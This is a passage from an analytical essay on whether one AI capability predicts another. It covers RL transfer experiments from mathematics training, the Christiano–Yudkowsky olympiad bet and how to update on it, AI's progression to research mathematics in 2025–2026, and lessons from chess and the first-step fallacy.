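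Transfer to near tasks can be large. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on software tasks raised a model's scores on six benchmarks of similar work. The model gained between 7.6 and 20 points on the four benchmarks released after the researchers had collected the training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. But most linking claims need far transfer, for which the evidence is much more mixed.

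### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first audited more than 20 open reasoning models that did well on mathematics exams. They compared each model with the one it started from. The comparison used three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science and programming), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions).

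The audit covers 15 models. All nine trained with supervised fine-tuning had become worse at the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had improved. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, lost about as much relative to its gain in mathematics as LIMO-32B, the best supervised model of the same size. The models also differed in training data and starting point, so the audit has the same weakness as other comparisons of finished models.

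Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote out solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem 16 times and earned a reward whenever its final answer was correct. The scores, in per cent, were:

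| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
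| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods improved the model's mathematics, but whether the gains spread to other tasks depended on the method. After reinforcement learning, the model did better on all twelve benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, it was worse at programming, healthcare exams and all four non-reasoning tasks, and it had almost lost its ability to spot invented facts. A second copy, given supervised fine-tuning on shorter solutions, improved less at mathematics and also got worse at all four non-reasoning tasks.

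Huan and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' choice of words. They asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets and checked, at each point in a reply, whether the trained model ranked the next word differently from the base model. The reinforcement-learning copy differed at 14 places and the supervised copy at 158, often on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The supervised copy had apparently learned to deliberate over every request as if it were a hard mathematics problem.

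So a forecast that training on mathematics will improve some other ability is incomplete unless it also names the training method.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarised each model with a Transferability Index. For each benchmark, they calculated the relative gain, which is the new score minus the old one, divided by the old one. They averaged these within each group and divided the group's average by the average for mathematics:

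Index = (mean relative gain on the other group ÷ mean relative gain on mathematics) × 100%

For the reinforcement-learning copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks were 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211, which average 1.759. On the non-reasoning tasks they were 1.820, 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, which average 0.516. The index is 0.516 ÷ 1.759, or 29.3%, so nearly a third of the gain in mathematics appears to have spread to tasks that need little reasoning.

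Nearly all of the index's value comes from CoQA. The model's score on that task rose 18.2 points from 10%, a relative gain of 182%. A 6.3-point rise on MC-TACO counted as only 9% because the model started at 67.7%. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5%.

On the other reasoning tasks, the index for reinforcement learning is about 84% when calculated from the individual scores, but about 15% without ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7%. (Huan and colleagues report 79.6%, which is the ratio of the average gains in points rather than the result of their formula.) The supervised copy that learned from longer solutions has an index of about 86% on these tasks, although it had become worse at programming and healthcare exams. Without ACPBench, its index is about zero. Including this one benchmark with a low starting score therefore hides the difference between the two training methods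 that the experiment was designed to find.

The index also becomes unreliable when a model improves very little at mathematics, because it divides by that gain. The supervised copy that learned from shorter solutions has the highest index in the experiment, 741.5%, mainly because its mathematics hardly improved. Anyone using the index should publish the individual scores with it and recalculate it with each benchmark left out in turn.

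### Repeating the experiment

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with 48,000 problems from the same collection. They used the same Qwen base model and also Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already had some training in following instructions. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
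|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| GPQA | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HeadQA | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

With Qwen, the gains on other reasoning tasks appeared again but were smaller. The huge rise on ACPBench mostly disappeared, because the base model scored 54.3% in the new tests, compared with 10.7% in the old ones. Both teams used the same base model, so the difference must come from how they tested it, and most of the original "transfer" to planning was probably an elicitation problem. The small gains in following instructions and spotting invented facts became losses. With the new scores, Qwen's index for non-reasoning tasks is about 125% with CoQA and about −1% without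 it.

Gemma is a weaker test of the link because it barely improved at mathematics and so had little improvement to transfer. Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning again lowered scores, on ten of the 14 benchmarks for Qwen and on all 14 for Gemma. Gemma's scores may have fallen on more benchmarks because a Qwen model had written the worked answers. On GPQA, however, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's score to 56.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it only to 47.3%.

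Some of the losses come from changes in habit. Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which the model has to call a software tool to look up facts about axolotls. The base model made one correct call. After training on mathematics, the model made the same correct call but didn't stop there. It asked for the tool's output, made up further steps and repeated the call, which the test counted as a failure.

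### Learning something new, or using what was there

Neither team trained a copy on unrelated problems, so their results can't show whether mathematics was responsible for the gains or whether any practice at reasoning would have done as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, came closer to testing this. They gave copies of a smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from a single domain, and then tested each copy in all four domains. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The copies gained this many percentage points:

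| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems about liars improved the model's mathematics 94% as much as training on mathematics did. The logic problems probably didn't teach the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had already learned a lot of mathematics from the text it was first trained on, and that practice in any of the domains brought this out. Training on mathematics improved the model's logic only 12% as much as training on logic did.

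The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored about 10% before training on mathematics and only 19.6% after. Much of that gain may have come from the model more often finishing with an answer in the expected form.

These percentages compare the gain from training on A with the gain from training on B itself. They are easier to interpret than the Transferability Index, because a low starting score affects both gains, but they require an extra training run. *Magistral* (2025) contains enough data to calculate them for a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Training on mathematics raised its programming score by 15.6 points, 78% of the gain from training on programming. Training on programming raised its mathematics score by 58% as much as training on mathematics did.

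If training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, the base model should sometimes solve the same problems when given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On a single attempt, the base model was right 16% of the time and the model trained on mathematics 33%. Over all 1,024, the base model solved 27 problems at least once and the trained model 25, a difference that could easily be chance. So the training made the model more reliable but didn't let it solve more of the problems. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, training on mathematics did let the model solve more problems. It solved 51 of the 100 at least once, up from 34 before training.

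*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities already in the base model, and finds the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Transfer experiments are therefore good evidence about a second capability that models already show occasionally, but much weaker evidence about one that no model has shown.

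### When gains don't spread

Transfer should be weakest when the second task needs a skill that the model lacks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to build binary search trees, which store numbers in order, and tested it on k-d trees, which do something similar for points in space. The new task needed one extra skill, dividing a set of points along a chosen dimension. The model improved only a little on k-d trees, whereas training on them directly produced much larger gains. When a linking claim says that A is a component of B, one other missing component may therefore be enough to hold B back.

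The link from mathematics to programming is the one researchers have tested most, and their results range widely. Besides the large gain for Mistral's model and the smaller ones for Qwen:

- Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, found that standard reinforcement learning on mathematics raised programming scores by about 3 points in two small models, and scores on general reasoning by about 1 point.
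- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that programming and science scores stayed flat at every model size, even though the models improved on mathematics tests they had not trained on.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse.
- *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on mathematics always failed to generalise to programming, and the reverse.

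These experiments used different models, tests and amounts of training, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. A forecaster could support almost any view of the link by citing only one of them.

Models also make small gains on tasks further from mathematics. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that practised mathematical proofs by studying textbooks gained 1.7 points on a test of finding information and 2.3 points on a test of learning from long documents. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained small models to act in one simulated environment and tested them in others. The models usually improved in the new environments, but much less than in the one where they had practised.

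On the whole, these experiments support the assumption behind the five questions about checking and practice, that a model has to practise in the second domain or a similar one. They don't settle it, because none of them tested whether training on checkable problems improves judgement about questions such as which experiment to run next.

### Small models and large companies

Most of these experiments used fairly small models, with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and short training runs. Huan and colleagues stopped after 140 steps of reinforcement learning, and Cheng and colleagues took most of their measurements after 200. When Cheng and colleagues continued to step 350, the trend from the first 200 steps predicted later scores well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning. Short runs may therefore be a poor guide to transfer after longer training. The largest companies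 train bigger models on far more tasks, and they rarely publish experiments like these on those models.

The order of training matters as well. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score ended up 12.9 points lower than after science training alone. Mixing mathematics, science and logic problems in one run gave higher scores in science and logic than training on either alone, but lowered the mathematics score by about two points. An experiment that trains on one domain may therefore exaggerate the losses a company would see when training on many.

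That mixing also makes it hard for outsiders to recognise transfer when a new model appears. Cheng and colleagues tested a small version of it by adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training. Qwen's score on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, rose from 21.0% to 30.2%, compared with 23.6% after training on mathematics alone. Someone who knew only about the mathematics training might credit it with the whole 9.2-point gain, though on its own it had produced only 2.6 points. A forecast that training on mathematics would improve programming would then seem to have come true, mostly because the developers had also trained the model on programming. That apparent success would be a poor reason to expect mathematics training to improve an ability for which the developers have no training problems.

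## Worked case: olympiad mathematics and research mathematics

In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture from 1946. A forecast in the summer of 2025 that research mathematics would follow olympiad gold within a year would have been right. That doesn't show whether the medal was a good reason to expect the research result, because AI was improving at almost everything in those ten months.

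We know more about this case than about most because two people bet years earlier on whether an AI would win the medal, and one of them wrote down what he would conclude if it did.

### The bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI safety researchers, disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, but struggled to find a question that they would answer differently and that would be resolved soon. In November 2021 they chose the olympiad. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

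Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, under the contest's time limits, at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's probability was under 8% and Yudkowsky's was over 16%. An existing challenge also required the AI to be open-source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast whether the technical ability would exist.

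Christiano considered gold a noisy measure. Contestants sometimes win it with only four problems, a computer can solve many geometry problems by brute-force algebra, and the AI could get an easy paper in any of four years. A reader who had served on the jury of a harder contest gave the example of the 2015 olympiad, where a specialised program might score 35 points out of 42 without coming close to solving the sixth problem. So Christiano added a second forecast, of 4%, that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined "hardest" in advance as problem 6, with problem 3 taking its place if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

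He then wrote how gold would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would go from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in what AI can do, would go from 30% to about 50%. He also listed subjects on which gold would tell him little:

- deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems;
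- whether to trust trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate;
- whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving;
- whether companies will invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before it transforms the world, since theorem proving has little economic value.

Bronze or silver would not change his mind at all. Neither man forecast when AI would solve open problems, so the bet links olympiad gold to transformative AI.

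### What the numbers commit him to

Christiano's figures imply others that he did not state. Gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a Bayes factor of 2. Given his 8% overall chance of gold, this implies a 12.8% chance of gold if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't. For hard takeoff, gold would move his odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of about 2.3.

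His two possible conclusions also have to average out to his starting point. If gold has an 8% chance and would take him to 40%, then the absence of gold must take him to x, where

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

which gives x = 23.7%.

| | Before | After gold | After no gold | Bayes factor of gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 2.3 |

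Four olympiads without gold would have lowered his first figure by just over one percentage point, because he already expected no gold. Someone who gave gold a 50% chance, and agreed that it would double the odds, would have had to lower their estimate from 25% to 10% without it. A forecaster can consistently treat success as strong evidence and failure as almost none only if they thought success was unlikely.

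The same method can score the two men's forecasts against each other. Gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast (taken as exactly 16%) as on Christiano's, so it would earn Yudkowsky one bit, a doubling of the odds. Christiano gave no gold a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, a ratio of 1.095, so that result would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. By his own forecast, each man could expect to gain only 0.04 or 0.05 of a bit on average, so the bet was never likely to settle much.

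A reader objected that even one bit was too much credit, given how little time either man had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, which is poor evidence about whose view of AI is right.

### The medal arrives

Google and OpenAI announced their results in July 2025. A prediction market on the bet later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome, so Yudkowsky won his bit. One person following the bet remarked that by then they had lost track of what the disagreement behind it had been.

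Christiano had also written that if an AI won gold in some years but not all, and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by less. The only gold came in 2025, when the AI systems failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under his definition. By this rule, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have ended up between 25% and 40%. It will be years before we know whether it was right to raise it at all.

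Others had linked the same medal to much larger claims. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalled that three years earlier he had asked Sanderson, a mathematics educator, whether an AI that could win olympiad gold would be an artificial general intelligence. Sanderson had replied that it would be just another benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

### Why the medal showed little

Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued a few weeks after the contest that an unlucky set of problems had made the result uninformative. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The AI systems solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and missed the one rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time had reached 50.

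AI had already solved problems at least as hard as those five:

| AI system | Contest | Rating of hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | IMO 2024 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | US olympiad 2025 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (public model, best of four attempts) | IMO 2025 | 25 |
| Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal systems | IMO 2025 | 25 |

The medal therefore showed that the hardest problems the new systems could solve were rated somewhere between 25 and 50, which added little to what was already known. A problem rated about 40 that needed some creativity would have been much more informative.

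The solutions also looked familiar to Burnham. Problem 1 concerns lines drawn through a triangle of points, and a person can solve it by noticing that one line must run along a side of the triangle. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra. Anyone who tries the obvious substitutions can solve Problem 3.

Burnham did see one advance, in reliability. The systems could submit only one answer to each problem, and they wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no machine could check. Reliability matters for research because proofs there are longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred.

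Even the advance in reliability may have come partly from elicitation. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported getting gold-medal performance from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro just by organising its attempts better. If so, the ability existed before July 2025, and a forecaster in Christiano's position should have made most of the update earlier, in small steps as AI solved harder and harder problems, and little of it on the day of the medal.

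### From contest problems to open ones

The people who set an olympiad problem know that it has a solution and that a teenager can find it in a few hours. In research, nobody may know whether a statement is true, let alone how long a proof would be.

Many of the first open problems that AI attempted came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them. They are convenient for testing AI because there are so many, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most solutions have no wider implications. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked on open Erdős problems, and only 6.5% of its answers were useful. In January 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at "about the level of a contest problem" (Alberto 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*).

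A test called First Proof then gave AI systems questions from mathematicians' own research. In the first round, Google's and OpenAI's internal systems at least partly solved eight problems, while members of the public using released models managed three. The companies may have had better models or undisclosed help from mathematicians, so the organisers planned to check in a second round how the answers were produced.

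The first result that impressed almost everyone came in May 2026, on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had conjectured to be possible. The mathematician Noga Alon described the problem as "arguably the best known" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra.

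In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave new results on ten old problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group (roughly, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot imitate). Another concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network has to be before any colouring of its links must contain a triangle of one colour. The model showed that this size grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. The model produced the arguments and translated each one into code for the proof checker Lean, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, read this as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

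OpenAI did report how many problems its model attempted for its next release. In September it had announced that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth a million dollars each. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one of them, it succeeded on about 9%. This isn't directly comparable with Aletheia's 6.5%, because the problems were different and the October figure is a share of problems attempted, not of answers given. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and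 revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results then had a machine-checkable version.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. He had guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, 2026, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

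So the lag after olympiad gold depends on what counts as research mathematics:

| Second capability | First result that meets it | Months after gold |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a little-known open problem | Minor Erdős problems, by the end of 2025 | 5 or fewer |
| Solve a prominent open problem without human help | Unit distance, May 2026 | 10 |
| Solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Navier-Stokes, September 2026 | 14 |
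| Solve open problems by the hundred | OpenAI's release, October 2026 | 15 |
| Do everything that a research mathematician does | None so far | |

Good forecasters and leading experts underestimated the pace even late in the sequence. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a group with excellent forecasting records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that Litt conceded a major bet about what AI could do in mathematics.

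### Which kinds of research AI does well

A few days after OpenAI published its ten results, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that the most famous results were nearly all examples or counterexamples, meaning single objects whose existence settles a question. The models could also prove general theorems, but their best theorems were less striking than their best examples.

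He doubted that this was because models have a special talent for finding objects. Almost any theorem can be rewritten as a statement that something exists, and mathematicians trying to prove one spend much of their time looking for things, such as a useful intermediate property. His explanation was that models know an enormous amount of mathematics and can make a huge number of attempts, which suits problems where the best approach is to try many known ideas until one works. Consistent with this, experts who studied the AI solutions were often amazed at first, then found that the approach was not very new and that a specialist with the right hint could have found it.

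Gowers thought the models still lacked a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. If a proof takes 12 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are a trillion possible paths, too many to consider carefully. A mathematician who can reliably reject eight of the ten moves at each step has only 4,096 paths left. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

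He saw two reasons why models might not learn this judgement quickly from training. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models rarely see how anyone chose a direction, and a system that can try everything has little need to learn what to skip. He still expected models to acquire it, probably quite soon. He would be confident that they had if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought of trying and greatly improved on all the earlier bounds.

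The Riemann proof has already made part of this out of date. It is a theorem about infinitely many numbers, and it is more famous than any counterexample AI has found. It is unclear whether the proof passes his test. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like breadth than a single new idea. Alpöge also guided the work for months, so some of the judgement may have been his. Nobody understands the proof yet. Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it so far, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

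### Why finding proofs is only part of the job

A mathematician also has to think of theorems worth proving, write up the results and understand them. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI made the author about 50% more productive, although it could often do in minutes what used to take hours. The author compared this to a faster plane, which doesn't shorten the journey from London to Rome much because the passenger still has to get to the airport and wait to board.

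The estimated 50% productivity gain means that a 30-hour piece of work now takes 20 hours, so AI saves a third of the time. The parts that AI speeds up must therefore have taken at least a third of the time before. If AI now does them almost instantly, they took about a third, and making them even faster would hardly help. Further gains would have to come from the other two-thirds, or from a different way of working, which the author thinks likely.

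Pixton (2026), in *llms in math 2026*, gave a similar account in August. The models speed up jobs such as coding, but those never took much of his time, and a better understanding of the mathematics would help him more. He thought 2026 was the year AI began to help with that on balance, though the effect was still small.

These reports come from two people, who wrote them before the release of the models that solved the hardest problems. A department that replaced its mathematicians with those models would still need someone to decide what is worth knowing.

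### Cause, common cause or coincidence

There are three ways to explain why research results followed olympiad gold so closely. Olympiad skill might have caused research skill, because models that had learned to write rigorous proofs could apply that ability to open problems. Both might have a common cause, such as more computing power and better training for reasoning in general. Or the two might be largely unrelated and have arrived within a year of each other by coincidence.

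We cannot tell a direct cause from a common cause by the timing alone. Suppose that in July 2025 three forecasters had estimated the chance of AI solving a prominent open problem within a year. The one who believed in a direct cause might have given 50%, the one who believed in a common cause also 50%, and the one who believed in coincidence 10%. The unit distance result was then five times as probable under either causal explanation as under coincidence. Someone who started out thinking the three explanations equally likely should now give the two causal ones about 45% each and coincidence about 9%.

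Other evidence favours a common cause. OpenAI's ten results came from an early version of Astra, a general model that also does well on ARC-AGI-3's games, and the Riemann proof came from Claude, which many people use to write software. Neither company needed a separate system for research mathematics. dynomight remembers the models as "interesting toys" in the summer of 2025, sometimes useful in early autumn, often useful by late autumn and astonishing by early 2026. General progress would produce a steady rise like this, and the month of the medal does not stand out in it. Training experiments on small models also support a common cause. Yang and colleagues improved a model's mathematics almost as much with puzzles about liars as with mathematics problems.

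Training on contest proofs probably still contributed something directly to research ability. Research requires the reliability that Burnham noticed, because a long proof needs many correct steps in a row, and training on contest proofs is a natural way to improve that reliability. The companies haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to tell how much this contributed.

The medal was therefore most likely a sign of general progress, and a weak one for someone already following AI's results on olympiad problems. The short lag is probably due more to proofs scoring well on the checklist of five questions about checking and practice. A forecast of research mathematics based on the medal alone was correct but poorly supported.

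### What would have told them apart in 2025

Forecasters could have separated the explanations in the summer of 2025 by writing down what each one predicted for tests that were already possible:

| Test | Direct cause | Common cause | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train copies of one model on olympiad problems, on programming and on logic puzzles, then give them research questions | The olympiad copy improves most | All the copies improve by similar amounts | The olympiad copy barely improves |
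| Compare many models' olympiad and research scores, after removing the effect of general ability | Still correlated | No longer correlated | Unrelated from the start |
| Give research questions to a specialised olympiad system such as AlphaProof | It does well for its general ability | It does worse than a general model with the same olympiad score | Its olympiad score says nothing about the result |

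Famous open problems would have been too hard for every model in 2025. Small results from unfinished papers would have been a better test, because their authors know the answers, the models can't have seen them, and some of the results are easy enough for a weak model to prove. First Proof used questions of roughly this kind a few months later.

Only a company could have run the first test on the largest models, but outsiders could have run the second on public models, using only computation and some mathematicians' time to mark the answers. Few strong models were available in 2025, so the result would have been uncertain, but it would still have been better evidence about research mathematics than five fairly easy olympiad problems.

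## What follows when the first capability arrives without the second

AI systems progressed from olympiad gold to research mathematics within a year, but mastering chess did not bring them general intelligence, although serious researchers had linked the two for decades. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

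IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but it could not hold a conversation. After an earlier match, which Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue chose extraordinarily good moves but could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Computers that could converse on almost any subject arrived about 25 years after Deep Blue's victory, and were built by training neural networks on text.

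Hofstadter expected the chess champion itself to be generally intelligent, so his forecast allowed no lag and one narrow champion was enough to refute it. Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim was about what the builders would have to understand. No machine can examine every possible continuation of a chess game, and they thought a good program would have to do roughly what people do and consider a few sensible moves. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explaining that such a search can work because the tree of possible chess moves branches only to a limited extent.

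Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and the machine that won used a method that gave no reason to expect general intelligence. Someone who forecasts that one capability implies another should therefore write down how they expect developers to achieve the first. If developers achieve it another way, the reason to expect the second may no longer apply.

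### The first-step fallacy

Deep Blue's admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found the same or similar wording in descriptions of IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Dreyfus described it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

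Calling something a first step assumes that a path leads from it to the goal, and that assumption is in doubt. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle on the path was common sense, and Mitchell agreed.

But calling such an inference a fallacy doesn't show that no path leads from the first capability to the second. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple learning machine, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few problems simple perceptrons could solve. Yet the perceptron was a first step, a rudimentary ancestor of the neural networks behind today's AI. Getting from there to a machine that could hold a conversation took some sixty years, surely longer than the newspaper's readers expected, and many other inventions.

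Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Mitchell that it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Deep Blue would have needed a new program to play draughts. People could see that difference at the time, which suggests checking how much developers would have to rebuild a system before it could attempt another task. GPT-3's successors, which share its basic design, now write software and prove theorems.

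Mitchell had cited Moravec's paradox to show that chess and Go, which people find hard, are relatively easy for machines. Ngo replied that, if so, we should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy for them too. Another reader objected that a board game has a fixed number of pieces and moves, whereas mathematics is open-ended. Ngo's suggestion has held up better than the objection, at least for mathematics.

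### Tasks that only a general AI could do

Some researchers have thought that certain tasks are so hard that any machine able to do them must be generally intelligent. Fanya Montalvo named such tasks AI-complete, by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, because mathematicians have shown how to turn each into any other. A 1987 doctoral thesis claimed that solving any one AI problem would likewise solve all the others.

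Nobody has proved anything of the kind for AI tasks. People have at various times put computer vision, translation and driving on the list. Waymo's cars now drive themselves around cities, and they can't do anything else. A defender of the label could answer that this is only a restricted version of driving, which is fair if they said beforehand which version they meant. If they keep redefining "real" driving as whatever the cars can't yet do, the label has no content.

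Conversation is a stronger candidate for a capability that implies others. People can ask almost anything in conversation, so a machine that could always pass as human would need many other abilities.

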